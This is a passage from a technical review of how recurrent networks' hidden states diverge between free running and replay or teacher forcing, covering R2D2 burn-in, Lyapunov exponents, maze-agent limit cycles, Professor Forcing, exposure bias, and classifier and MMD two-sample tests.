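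The sequences used for learning are 80 steps long and usually begin in the middle of an episode. Kapturowski and colleagues compared starting the network from a hidden state of zero with starting it from the stored state, which the agent had at that moment when it recorded the episode. They also tested a burn-in, in which the network processes the 20 or 40 steps before the sequence to reach a better hidden state but does not learn from them.

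A zero starting state is usually wrong in the middle of an episode. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025) point out in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* that the stored state also becomes less accurate with each change to the weights.

To measure the effect, Kapturowski and colleagues compared Q-values instead of hidden states. Let h_(t+i) be the stored state i steps into the sequence and ĥ_(t+i) the state that the current network reaches by replaying the observations. Let q(h) be the list of Q-values that the current output weights give for a state h. The Q-value discrepancy is

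ΔQ = |q(ĥ_(t+i)) - q(h_(t+i))| / |largest Q-value along the replayed sequence|

where the numerator is the straight-line distance between the two lists. Dividing by the largest Q-value makes the results comparable between tasks with different reward scales. Because the current output weights produce both lists, the discrepancy comes only from the difference between the hidden states.

Kapturowski and colleagues calculated ΔQ at the first and last of the 80 steps. Starting from a zero state gave the largest discrepancies, but they were much smaller at the last step than at the first, so the network partly recovered from a bad start. Combining the stored state with a burn-in gave the smallest discrepancy at the last step. Each agent was tested with the starting method it had trained with, so the differences reflect what the networks learned as well as how the replay began.

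A burn-in helps less when errors in the network's hidden state decay slowly. A network that keeps 80 per cent of an error at each step needs 21 steps to remove 99 per cent of it, so a 40-step burn-in is ample. If it keeps 99 per cent, it needs 458 steps. Two-thirds of the error then remains after the burn-in, and about 30 per cent remains at the end of the 120-step sequence.

Every burn-in length involves a trade-off between removing the effect of the starting state and keeping older information. If a 40-step burn-in leads to the same hidden state from every starting state, that hidden state depends only on the last 40 observations and contains no older information. A network that retains information about older events can recover it in replay only from the stored state, which may be why combining the stored state with burn-in worked best.

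### What the stored states can and cannot show

The stored states came from older weights, so some of the discrepancy is due to changes in the network rather than an error in the replay.

The one-unit agent shows how the two combine. Suppose it recorded an episode with its usual weight of 0.8 on the old state, and training has since lowered the weight to 0.7. The gap g_t between the replayed and the stored state then follows

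g_t = 0.7 g_(t-1) - 0.1 h_(t-1)

The first term is what remains of the earlier gap. The second is a new difference introduced at every step because the two weights differ by 0.1. With a stored start, the gap rises from zero to a typical size of 0.18, or 0.12 after normalisation. With a zero start, it falls from 1.05 to the same 0.18. A longer burn-in would not reduce the gap below this level, and there is no reason to want it lower, since by then the replayed state is the one the current network would compute.

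Separating the two effects requires a second reference. Researchers could replay the full episode from its true beginning with the current weights, and measure d_t between that replay and the one from the doubtful starting state. This distance would decay to zero in the one-unit agent. The distance between the full replay and the stored states would measure the effect of the weight change.

Full replays take a lot of computation when the observations are images, because a convolutional network has to process each image before the recurrent layer can use it. Clark and colleagues calculate that R2D2 with a 40-step burn-in needs 15,360 passes through the convolutional network for each batch of 64 sequences, a third of them for burn-in steps. Their method, RISE, feeds the recurrent layer the outputs of a fixed, pretrained image network. Because that network is fixed, its outputs don't change,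 so the program can store them and rerun the recurrent layer over the past 160 observations with little computation. RISE needs 512 convolutional passes per batch, but each batch updates only 256 Q-values, compared with 5,120 in R2D2.

Stale states do not always harm learning. Schlegel and colleagues used gradient information to refresh the hidden states stored in their experience replay, and found little difference from leaving them stale. Clark and colleagues stored the outputs of the agent's image network, which changes during training, so the inputs to the recurrent layer were stale rather than its starting state. Performance fell only slightly. Neither result includes a distance between old and new states, so the states may have changed very little or the agents may have tolerated a larger change.

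### Small output gaps and large state gaps

Hidden states can be far apart even when ΔQ is small. In the corridor of a T-shaped maze, the best action is to move forward whichever cue the agent saw, so two hidden states that store different cues can give nearly the same Q-values until the agent reaches the junction. A researcher who compares outputs only at the first and last steps of a sequence will miss the error if both steps fall in the corridor.

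A small difference in hidden state can produce a large ΔQ when the output weights are large. If the hidden states of a one-unit agent differ by 0.05, the normalised distance is 0.03. If one action's Q-value is 20 times the hidden state, that Q-value differs by 1. With a largest Q-value of 2, ΔQ is 0.5.

ΔQ also doesn't measure behaviour directly. Suppose the stored state gives two actions Q-values of 100 and 101, and the replayed state gives them 101 and 100. The preferred action has changed, yet ΔQ is only √2/101 = 0.014. If the values are instead 1 and 2 for the stored state and 2 and 3 for the replayed one, the preferred action is the same, but ΔQ is √2/3 = 0.47. The state distance, the Q-value discrepancy and the share of steps with the same preferred action measure different things, and a program that computes one can report the others with almost no extra computation.

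### When a small error grows

For long sequences, how fast an error shrinks or grows matters more than its initial size. The Lyapunov exponent is the average change per step in the natural logarithm of a very small error, taken over a long run. Nearby states converge if the exponent is negative and separate if it is positive. A network with many units has an exponent for each independent direction, and the largest usually determines how fast a random error shrinks or grows.

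For the exponent under a fixed input, both runs receive the same recorded observations. The one-unit agent's error is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, so the exponent is ln 0.8 = -0.22. In free running, the two runs share environmental noise, but each receives observations that depend on its own actions. This feedback reduces the error further, multiplying it by 0.3 at each step, so the exponent is ln 0.3 = -1.20.

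The two exponents can even have opposite signs:

| Weight on the old state | Feedback from the agent's action | Error factor per step in replay | Error factor per step in free running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | -0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1.1 | -0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

In the second row, the agent is stable while it acts for itself because its actions cancel errors faster than its update amplifies them. Replay removes that correction, so an error of any size grows by 10 per cent per step. Even self-replay from the exact starting state eventually fails, because a rounding error of one part in ten million, typical of 32-bit arithmetic, reaches a size of 1 after about 170 steps. A researcher who saw the two recordings separate might look for a bug in the replay program, when the cause is an instability that feedback had hidden.

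The third row is the opposite case, where the error decays in replay but the agent's actions reinforce it in free running. *Local Dynamics in Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) contains the same result for large networks that receive their own output as input. A network that is stable with its output disconnected may be unstable once the output is fed back, because the feedback adds eigenvalues that can lie outside the range of the others.

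Ger and Barak, for example, found a growing oscillation in an agent early in training. They analyzed this stage with the network's recurrent weights set to zero, because training had barely changed them. Under a fixed input, such a network would lose any error in its hidden state after one step, but the joint system of network and environment is unstable. Its two main eigenvalues are 1 ± √σ, where σ measures how strongly the network's output responds to its input and is slightly negative at this stage. With an illustrative σ of -0.1, each eigenvalue has a magnitude of √1.1 ≈ 1.05, so an error grows about elevenfold over a 50-step episode. This agent would still get a perfect score on a replay test, so researchers need to state whether the exponent they measured is for the network alone or for the joint system.

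### Driving maze agents with a repeated sequence

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, by Li and Liu (2025), used replay to look for stable patterns in an agent's hidden state. The agent has a GRU, moves through random 10 × 10 mazes and sees only the nine cells around it. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state. After several attempts it settles on a short route and repeats it, so its position follows a closed loop.

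Li and Liu asked whether the hidden state follows a loop too. They first looked for a period T after which both the position and the hidden state repeatedly return to within a small tolerance of their earlier values. Because a loop can be unstable, they also added small errors to the hidden state at points on the loop and measured whether the errors grew. A stable loop that attracts nearby states is called a limit cycle.

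They then removed the maze and used a procedure they call cyclic stimulation. They took the observations from one good route, set the network to a random hidden state and fed it those observations repeatedly. If the hidden state settles into the same loop from many starting points, the loop has a wide range of attraction.

Li and Liu give three reasons for preferring cyclic stimulation to recording hidden states directly in the maze. Agents often take poor or random routes while exploring, the recorded routes may not include the ones a researcher needs, and a recording cannot show whether the network is driving the behaviour or responding to its surroundings. Cyclic stimulation addresses the first two problems well because the researcher picks the route. On the third, it shows how the network responds when its actions have no effect, but not whether the network would have chosen the route.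 Li and Liu therefore kept only the runs in which the network's actions matched those on the original route.

This filter is essential, because a network that forgets its starting state will follow a loop under almost any repeated input. If the one-unit agent receives observations that alternate between 1 and -1, its hidden state settles into alternating between 0.56 and -0.56 from every starting state. Those values follow from the input and the weight of 0.8, so they do not mean that the agent has a strategy of alternating. In a noise-free environment, its own feedback would produce an observation of 0.28 where the recording has 1, and the oscillation would die out.

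The reported exponents support stability but leave its strength uncertain. Li and Liu describe values of -0.1 to -0.4 as common for mature cycles, but their histogram for the trained network peaks at about -0.004 after errors of size 0.01. An error halves in about 7 steps at an exponent of -0.1, and in about 170 steps at -0.004. The histogram for an untrained network peaks at +0.028, so the sign of the exponent distinguishes the two networks.

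The length of the measurement can affect these values considerably. In the one-unit agent, an error of 0.01 shrinks to the level of rounding error, about 0.0000001, in about 52 steps. If a researcher averages over 1,000 steps, the remaining 948 contribute nothing, and the estimate is -0.012 instead of -0.22. Growing errors also level off once they are as large as the activity itself. Long measurements are therefore better evidence for the sign of an exponent than for its size. Plotting log d_t against time avoids the problem, because the researcher can read the slope before the curve flattens.

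### Cycles in real interaction

A later study with the same first author, *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found similar loops while agents were acting for themselves. The researchers trained agents on mazes and on Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. They used two training methods and three types of recurrent network. The agents played the same level repeatedly, carrying their hidden state over from one episode to the next. Once an agent's behaviour had settled, its hidden state traced a closed loop.

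Li and colleagues tested stability by running pairs of simulations that differed by a tiny error and averaging the change in the logarithm of the gap over 1,000 steps. In a maze task and the game Jumper, the resulting exponents were mostly negative for trained agents and positive for random networks. After larger disturbances to the hidden state, most agents returned to their loop quickly. Recovery took much longer in the games Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies or other fish keep moving and the agent rarely receives the same sequence of observations twice.

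It is not entirely clear how much these larger disturbances test the feedback loop. Li and colleagues write that they changed only the hidden state and left the environment's dynamics and "observation stream" otherwise unchanged. The test was a replay if the observations stayed fixed even when the agent's actions changed, but free running if they could respond to the new actions.

For very small errors, the distinction matters less in these tasks than in the one-unit agent. A maze agent chooses among four moves. If an error is too small to change any of its choices, the agent follows the same path and receives the same observations, just as in a replay. The feedback has an effect only when an action changes, and the two paths may then separate abruptly. An exponent measured from tiny errors therefore gives little information about how well the agent recovers from a wrong turn.

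Li and colleagues attribute the loops to the repetition in the task. Each return to the start leads to similar observations, so the network's input is roughly periodic. They prove that if the inputs repeat every T steps and each update multiplies the gap between any two states in a region by at most λ < 1, then a full period multiplies it by at most λ^T. The region therefore contains exactly one loop, and every state in the region converges to it.

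The proof is sound, but the evidence that trained networks meet its condition is weaker. Li and colleagues examined the eigenvalues of a continuous-time approximation at 50 points on one maze agent's loop and found that all had negative real parts. Negative real parts in the approximation do not ensure that errors shrink in the discrete updates the network performs. For example, the approximation of the update h_t = -1.5 h_(t-1) has a negative rate, -1.5 - 1 = -2.5, but each step of the update makes an error 50 per cent larger. The paired simulations are more convincing because they use the real updates.

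### Do the two kinds of cycle coincide?

Li and colleagues also fed a trained maze network a repeating sequence of observations, starting from 100,000 random hidden states. After 1,000 steps, they kept the runs that returned to within about 0.00001 of the same hidden state after each repetition. They then checked whether the network's top-ranked actions matched the recorded ones at every step.

Most of the stable loops failed this check. Li and colleagues call the failed loops "ghost orbits" because the repeated input sustains them, but the agent's own actions would not produce that input. The loops that passed formed small, separate clusters. So replay can produce far more cycles than occur in real interaction.

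All 100,000 runs received the same observations, yet they ended in many different loops. The distance between two runs in different loops levels off above zero, however long the replay continues, so a burn-in from a bad starting state could leave this network in a ghost orbit. How likely this is in practice depends on the starting states. Li and colleagues drew each unit's value from a standard normal distribution, which puts about a third of the values outside the range of -1 to 1 in which a GRU's units normally stay. Some of the ghost orbits may therefore be unreachable from any state the agent visits.

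There is a good argument that the loops that pass the check could occur in free running. If the maze is deterministic and the agent always takes its preferred action, an agent that starts the route with a hidden state from such a loop will make the recorded moves. It will therefore receive the recorded observations, return to the same hidden state, and repeat the route.

An intervention by Li and colleagues provides some support. At the start of an episode, they gave maze agents a hidden state from a settled loop. Agents usually took about 250 steps to settle on a route, but most took about 50 with the implanted state. The effect remained when the researchers kept only the part of the hidden state most closely related to the route and randomised the rest. If the implanted states came from the filtered replays, as the rest of the analysis suggests, then states found in replay can guide an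 agent that is acting on its own.

Matching actions do not show that a filtered loop is the one the agent would enter on its own, because different hidden states can lead to the same actions and more than one cluster may pass the check. The closure error of 0.00001 does not show this either, because it compares a loop with itself one period later. Li and Liu describe the loops with matching actions as the same cycle as in real behaviour, but they base this on the actions, not on a distance between hidden states.

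A researcher could use the per-timestep distance, d_t, to test directly whether replay leads to the same hidden-state cycle as free running. They would record one period of the hidden state in free running, replay that period's observations from random starting states until the network settles, and calculate d_t at matching points of the route. If the normalised distance falls to about the size of the closure error, the two cycles coincide. If it levels off well above that while the actions still match, the network has settled into a second cycle that produces the same behaviour.

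## Professor Forcing: can a classifier tell the two modes apart?

The per-timestep distance requires two runs with the same inputs, so it can't compare free running with foreign replay. One alternative is to give a classifier hidden states from both modes and test whether it can tell which mode each state came from. In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) built such a classifier into the training of recurrent sequence models that generate text, handwriting and sound. These models aren't agents, but they also run in two modes.

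### Teacher forcing and free-running generation

A sequence model predicts the next element of a sequence from the earlier ones. In teacher forcing, the standard training method, the network receives the true previous element at every step, even if it predicted something else. If the training text begins "the cat sat" and the network predicts "dog" after "the", its next input is still "cat". When the network generates text on its own, there is no true text to follow, so its own prediction, "dog", becomes the next input.

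So teacher forcing corresponds to foreign replay, and generation to acting. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) states the correspondence formally. The text so far is the state, the next word is the action, and the action's only effect is to add that word to the text. In these terms, teacher forcing is behaviour cloning, which trains an agent to copy an expert's actions in the states the expert visited.

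The analogy has limits because a sequence model has no separate environment. Its output is its next input, so every choice affects the hidden state directly. An agent's action usually affects the hidden state only through the next observation, and some actions, such as walking into a wall, may change nothing.

A gap between the modes also means something different in the two cases. A perfectly trained sequence model would generate sequences with the same distribution as its training data, so its hidden states would have the same distribution in both modes, and any difference is a sign of imperfect learning. A perfect maze agent can still have different hidden states in replay, because the recorded path follows a different route from its own.

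### Training a network to fool the discriminator

Lamb and colleagues ran a GRU network, the generator, in both modes and recorded its activity at every step. A second network, the discriminator, received a whole recording b and estimated the probability D(b) that b came from teacher forcing. In most experiments the discriminator consisted of two GRU networks, one reading the recording forwards and the other backwards, followed by a few ordinary layers.

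The two networks minimise different losses:

Discriminator: -log D(b_teacher) - log(1 - D(b_free))

Generator: -log P(training sequence) - log D(b_free)

The first term of the generator's loss is the usual prediction error. The second penalises the generator when the discriminator correctly classifies its activity as free-running. The penalty is 2.30 if D(b_free) is 0.1, and 0.69 if it is 0.5, which favours neither mode. Lamb and colleagues sometimes added a third term that also pulls the teacher-forced activity towards the free-running one.

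The one-unit agent shows why it helps to read whole sequences. Its states average zero in both modes but vary more in foreign replay. The best rule for a single state is to guess "replay" if it lies more than 1.30 from zero, which is right 61 per cent of the time. A classifier that reads 100 successive states can estimate the fraction of each state that carries over to the next. The true fraction is 0.3 in free running and 0.8 in replay, so guessing "replay" when the estimate exceeds 0.55 is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

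Professor Forcing helped most with long sequences. Lamb and colleagues trained handwriting models on 50-step sequences and generated samples of 1,000 steps. Volunteers preferred the Professor Forcing sample in 77 per cent of 768 comparisons with teacher forcing. For synthetic chanting, 29 listeners rated Professor Forcing 2.20 and teacher forcing 1.30 on average, on a three-point scale. In character-level text, the error on validation data fell only from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, and training took three times as long. Professor Forcing made no difference for word-level text or for speech models trained on sequences shorter than 100 steps.

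*PSG* (2026) lists this kind of adversarial matching as one of several remedies, alongside reinforcement learning and gradual exposure to the model's own output. It describes a newer method, self-forcing, as fully aligning training and generation.

### What the t-SNE plots can show

To check whether the hidden states had become more alike, Lamb and colleagues plotted them with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. At step 500 of the chanting task, states from the two modes occupied distinct regions of the plot when the network was trained by teacher forcing alone, but the regions largely overlapped with Professor Forcing. Over 30 plots for each method, the mean distance between the centres of the two regions fell from 3,000 to 1,800. The mean distance between a teacher-forced state and a free-running state fell from 22.8 to 16.4.

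These figures are hard to interpret. The distance between two centres can't exceed the average distance between members of the two sets, so 3,000 and 22.8 must be on different scales. Lamb and colleagues don't specify which, if either, is a distance between the original hidden states. The comparison also doesn't correct for scale. If Professor Forcing reduced all the network's activity by 28 per cent, the distance of 22.8 would fall to 16.4 without the modes matching any better.

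Distances in a t-SNE plot are weak evidence because the method is designed to keep close neighbours together but doesn't preserve the distances between groups. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the sizes and relative positions of clusters in these plots may not reflect the original data.

Even the presence of separate clusters can mislead. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which t-SNE draws two clear clusters from points that are almost equally far apart. In another example, t-SNE turns two distinct clusters and one badly placed point into a shapeless blob. The separation under teacher forcing could therefore be exaggerated, and the overlap under Professor Forcing could hide a remaining difference. Averaging over 30 plots reduces random variation between them, but not a distortion they all share.

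### Turning the discriminator into a measure

A classifier can work on the original hidden states, without a plot. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the general method. Researchers label each example by its source, train a classifier on part of the data, and measure its accuracy on the rest. With equal numbers from each source, 50 per cent accuracy means the classifier found no difference.

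The discriminator from Professor Forcing is a poor choice for this test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab warn that a discriminator trained alongside a generator may overfit to that generator's quirks. Lamb and colleagues also controlled the discriminator's accuracy during training by pausing its updates above 99 per cent and letting it influence the generator only above 75 per cent. In the character-level task, it received the characters as well as the hidden states, so it could have recognised the mode from the text alone. A fair test requires a new classifier, trained on hidden states after the generator's weights are fixed.

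If the two modes don't differ and the n test examples are independent, the classifier's accuracy varies around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 50/√n percentage points. For 1,000 examples this is 1.6 points, so an accuracy above 52.6 per cent would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time. But successive hidden states are correlated, so each episode should go entirely into either the training set or the test set, as with decoders.

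Splitting by episode doesn't make the states within a test episode independent. Suppose the 1,000 test states come from 20 episodes. If the classifier labels all the states in an episode alike, there are only 20 independent results, and the standard deviation of the accuracy is 11 points. To account for this, researchers can use a permutation test, in which they randomly reassign the mode labels to whole episodes, repeat the analysis many times, and compare the real accuracy with the resulting range of accuracies. They can also compare the real accuracy with the null baseline.

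**Choosing a classifier.** An accuracy of 50 per cent rules out only differences the classifier could have found. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, show that the accuracy of Fisher's linear discriminant classifier is an efficient test for a difference in means when both sets have the same known covariance. In the one-unit agent, the means are equal and only the variances differ, so this classifier, with its cut-off midway between the means, would score 50 per cent.

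Accuracy is also a poor measure of the size of a difference once that difference is large. For two normal distributions with equal variance, accuracy is 97.7 per cent when the means are 4 standard deviations apart and over 99.99 per cent when they are 8 apart. Small differences across many units can also add up. If each of 64 independent units shifts by a quarter of a standard deviation, a classifier that uses one unit is right 55 per cent of the time, and one that uses all 64 is right 84 per cent of the time. The kernel test also measures differences between distributions, but it does not require training a classifier.

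A strong classifier may tell the two modes apart using a trivial cue. Lopez-Paz and Oquab distinguished real photographs from generated ones with near-perfect accuracy for every generator, however good its images looked. Faint checkerboard patterns were enough to identify the generated images.

In agents, the time step can play the same role. Suppose free-running episodes last 50 steps, replays last 100, and the hidden state reflects the time elapsed. With equal numbers of states from each mode, a classifier that labels states after step 50 "replay" and earlier ones "free-running" is right for every free-running state and half the replayed ones. Its accuracy is 75 per cent, even if the two modes have identical states at every time step they share.

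The simplest remedy is to compare only time steps that occur equally often in both sets. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) instead weights the examples in one set to match the other. Here, replayed states from the first 50 steps get a weight of 2 and later ones get 0. The classifier is still right for every free-running state, but its weighted accuracy on replayed states is zero, so its overall accuracy returns to 50 per cent.

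A classifier can also use the agent's location to tell the two modes apart. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) points out that a classifier fitted to an agent's own episodes can reflect which states the agent visits as well as what the network encodes. Matching the two sets of hidden states by position as well as time would reduce this problem.

A large enough sample makes even negligible differences statistically significant. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) uses a classifier to test whether a difference exceeds a chosen tolerance, instead of whether it is exactly zero. This suits recordings in which some difference is inevitable.

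### Language models that recover

Professor Forcing addresses exposure bias, where a model trained only on true sequences may do worse when it has to continue its own output. According to the usual account, each error makes the next more likely, so the generated text drifts further from real text.

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this account by changing the text a language model had to continue. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it real text, its own earlier output, real text with the words shuffled, or random words. The model continued real text and its own output about equally well. It still wrote fairly good sentences after shuffled text, and its output had some grammatical structure even after random words.

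He and colleagues then measured the effect in two ways. The first, EB-M, divides a quality score for continuations of real text by the score for continuations of other text. The second, EB-C, compares errors in the predicted probabilities of the next word. It divides the average error after other text by the average error after real text. In both cases, 1 means that the change of text makes no difference, and higher values mean that the model does worse without real text. These are the ranges for texts of 20 to 60 words:

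| Text to continue | EB-M (BLEU, a measure of overlap with real text) | EB-C (Jensen-Shannon divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own output | 0.998 to 1.003 | 1.011 to 1.027 |
| Shuffled real text | 1.059 to 1.102 | 1.869 to 1.886 |

The model's own output did little harm, and the effect did not grow with length. The results for shuffled text show that the measures can detect a damaged history. When the model wrote some words of its own after the shuffled text, the effect of the shuffling shrank as this stretch got longer, which He and colleagues call self-recovery. Human ratings also showed little harm from the model's own output, with a gap of about 1 per cent in quality and 3 per cent in consistency with the preceding text, and no strong increase with length.

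Their toy example suggests why training might limit exposure bias. Suppose a model's error is 0.4 after word A and zero after word B, and real text begins with each word half the time. The average error after real text is 0.2. If the model itself begins with A 90 per cent of the time, its average error is 0.36 and EB-C is 1.8. But a model that predicts better after B has probably seen B more often in training, so it should also choose B more often.

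These results don't show that the hidden states are the same in both modes, because He and colleagues measured only words and their probabilities. They also acknowledge that a model that ignores all previous words would pass their tests. The texts were also short, although lengths of 80 and 100 words gave similar results. Lamb and colleagues' plots showed a difference at step 500 of an audio sequence, so the two findings are compatible.

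### Does divergence accumulate?

Arora and colleagues got less reassuring results with longer texts. If a model's average error per step on real text is ε, its total error over T steps of its own text should lie between Tε, if errors don't accumulate, and T²ε, in the worst case. They generated texts of up to 512 tokens with GPT-2 and scored them against a version of the model fine-tuned on Wikipedia. The total error grew faster than linearly with text length.

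The excess over Tε was 61 per cent when the model always took the most probable word, 39 per cent with ordinary sampling, and 25 per cent with more random sampling. These effects are real but far below the worst case, which would be an excess of about 51,000 per cent at 512 tokens. Always taking the most probable word also led to heavy repetition. An agent that always takes its preferred action might get stuck in a similar way, so researchers should record how the agent chose its actions in each mode.

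More recent work also suggests that recovery depends on the task and the kind of error. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) found that quality dropped considerably when a model had to continue its own audio output, and that adding a refinement step greatly reduced the loss. This fits Lamb and colleagues' results, in which audio benefited but word-level text did not.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked language models to keep a running total over many turns and replaced their earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. The score counted only whether a model updated the previous total correctly, so an old mistake did not in itself make the new answer wrong. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect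 after an error-free history but still got worse as errors were added.

Qwen3 models that reasoned step by step before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. A system can stay stable after earlier errors by making little use of its history, so stable output is not evidence of good memory.

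Few of these studies examine hidden states, but *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) does. Garg and Beck trained small transformers on clean number sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers and compared the hidden states with those for the clean input. The model was more likely to answer correctly when the two states pointed in more similar directions. This similarity predicted success with a score of 0.80 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In larger pretrained models, linear probes found information that the similarity missed. The similarity is a paired measure, like the per-timestep distance.

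Total error can also grow with sequence length when the model is not getting worse. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) adds up a model's errors over each sequence and reports that the gap between free running and teacher forcing widens with length. But if free running adds a constant 0.01 to the error at every step, the gap is 1 after 100 steps and 2 after 200. We need the error at each step to tell whether the model is getting worse.

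Whether a deviation accumulates depends on how much of it survives each step, as with a wrong starting state. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes in its theory that later tokens never undo an earlier error, but self-recovery shows that this assumption can fail in practice.

Researchers can test for accumulation in an agent by training a separate classifier at each time step and plotting its accuracy. If the one-unit agent starts from zero in both modes, the best possible accuracy is 50 per cent at step 1, 55 per cent at step 2 and 60 per cent at step 5, and then levels off at 61 per cent. The two modes remain different throughout the recording, but the difference hardly grows after the first few steps.

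## Spike-train models: maximum mean discrepancy between free-running and data-driven activity

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two sets of states differ without training a classifier. It compares the similarity of pairs within each set with the similarity of pairs across the two sets. Arribas, Zhao and Park (2020), in *Rescuing neural spike train models from bad MLE*, used it on models that predict when a neuron fires. These models fitted recorded activity well but could produce far too many spikes when run on their own output. They are sequence models, not agents, but researchers can compute MMD for an agent's hidden states in the same way.

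### From pairs of states to a distance

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two states are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel

k(x, y) = exp(-|x - y|² / (2σ²))

which equals 1 for identical states and falls towards zero as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. With a width of 1, states one unit apart have a similarity of 0.61, and states three units apart have a similarity of 0.01.

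Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, set out the theory of MMD and the tests based on it. For free-running and replayed states, the squared MMD is

MMD² = (mean similarity of two free-running states) + (mean similarity of two replayed states) - 2 × (mean similarity of a free-running and a replayed state)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three means are equal and the result is zero.

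In the one-unit agent, the difference between two independent states is normally distributed, with variance s² equal to the sum of their variances. For a kernel width of 1, their mean similarity is 1/√(1 + s²). This gives 1/√3.198 = 0.559 for two free-running states, 1/√6.556 = 0.391 for two replayed states, and 1/√4.877 = 0.453 for one of each. The squared MMD is therefore 0.559 + 0.391 - 2 × 0.453 = 0.044, so MMD detects a shift that a comparison of means would miss.

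The name comes from an equivalent definition. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's average over one set and its average over the other, among all functions in a class of smooth functions. The function that gives this largest difference shows where the sets differ. For the one-unit agent, it is positive within 1.67 of zero, where free-running states are more common, and negative further out, where replayed states are more common.

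With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with a normal and a Laplace distribution that have the same mean and variance. Some other kernels, such as a polynomial kernel of degree two, can't distinguish distributions that share a mean and variance.

### Estimating MMD and testing it

From n free-running states x_i and m replayed states y_j, the unbiased estimate is

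MMD² ≈ [sum of k(x_i, x_j) over i ≠ j] / (n(n - 1)) + [sum of k(y_i, y_j) over i ≠ j] / (m(m - 1)) - 2 × [sum of k(x_i, y_j)] / (nm)

Suppose the free-running states are 0 and 1, and the replayed states are -2 and 2. The similarity within the first set is 0.607, the similarity within the second is almost zero, and the four similarities between the sets average 0.222. The estimate is 0.607 + 0.000 - 2 × 0.222 = 0.163.

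The condition i ≠ j leaves out each state's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Including these self-similarities makes the sets look more different than they are. If each set contains 20 independent free-running states from the one-unit agent, the estimate that includes them averages 0.044, which is also the true value between free running and foreign replay. The unbiased estimate averages zero here, so it is sometimes negative. A negative estimate means that the sample contains no sign of a difference.

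Researchers usually run a permutation test to decide whether an MMD estimate is larger than chance would produce, as they can for a classifier's accuracy. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, pool all the samples, then repeatedly split them at random into two sets of the original sizes and recompute the MMD. They conclude that the distributions differ if the original MMD exceeds, say, 95 per cent of the recomputed values. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) uses 2,000 permutations in its example.

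Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds that hold for any distribution and need no resampling, but these were much too high. They tested them on electrical recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, comparing moments with and without a spike, a neuron's brief electrical pulse. The better of these thresholds missed the difference in 38 per cent of trials in the first dataset and 99.7 per cent in the second. A threshold from resampling the pooled data missed it in 0 and 3.3 per cent, respectively, and a t-test, which compares only means, missed it in 42 and 100 per cent.

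### Choosing the kernel width

The squared MMD approaches zero if the kernel is very narrow, so that almost every pair of states counts as unrelated, or very wide, so that every pair counts as alike. As a compromise, Gretton and colleagues set the width to the median distance between states in the pooled sample. For the one-unit agent, this gives a width of about 1.3.

| Kernel width | Squared MMD in the one-unit agent |
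|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.044 |
| 1.3 (median rule) | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.0002 |

*Bellman Contraction under MMD* points out that MMD values from different kernels are not comparable, so the table doesn't show which width gives the best test. The best width depends on how the MMD value compares with its random variation. A researcher who follows an agent through training should use one width throughout, because recomputing the median at every checkpoint would change the scale of the measure as the agent changes.

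*Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) uses the median rule by default and cites a finding that widths above the median don't affect the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. This can't be true of every kind of shift, because a very wide kernel responds mainly to differences in means. In the one-unit agent, where only the variances differ, a test with a kernel width of 10 would need nine or ten times as many independent states as one with the median width to detect the shift equally well.

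The median rule isn't always best, even for a shift in means. Reddi and colleagues found that it maximised power for normal distributions with a Gaussian kernel, but much larger widths worked better for Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel. A researcher who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can combine several kernels in one test, as *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) does. Papers also define the width differently. Reddi and colleagues write the Gaussian kernel as exp(-|x - y|²/γ²), so their γ is √2 times σ.

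### Spike-train models that run out of control

A spike train is a record of when a neuron fires. Arribas and colleagues studied generalised linear models, which predict the number of spikes x_t in each short time step. The expected number is

λ_t = exp(w_1 x_(t-1) + w_2 x_(t-2) + ... + stimulus terms + b)

where the weights w form the history filter and b sets the baseline rate. The sum of weighted past spikes is the history term, the closest thing in the model to a recurrent hidden state.

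The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that best predict each time step from the recorded past. Arribas and colleagues call these predictions data-conditioned, and they are equivalent to predictions made under teacher forcing. In free running, the model predicts each time step from the spikes it has already generated.

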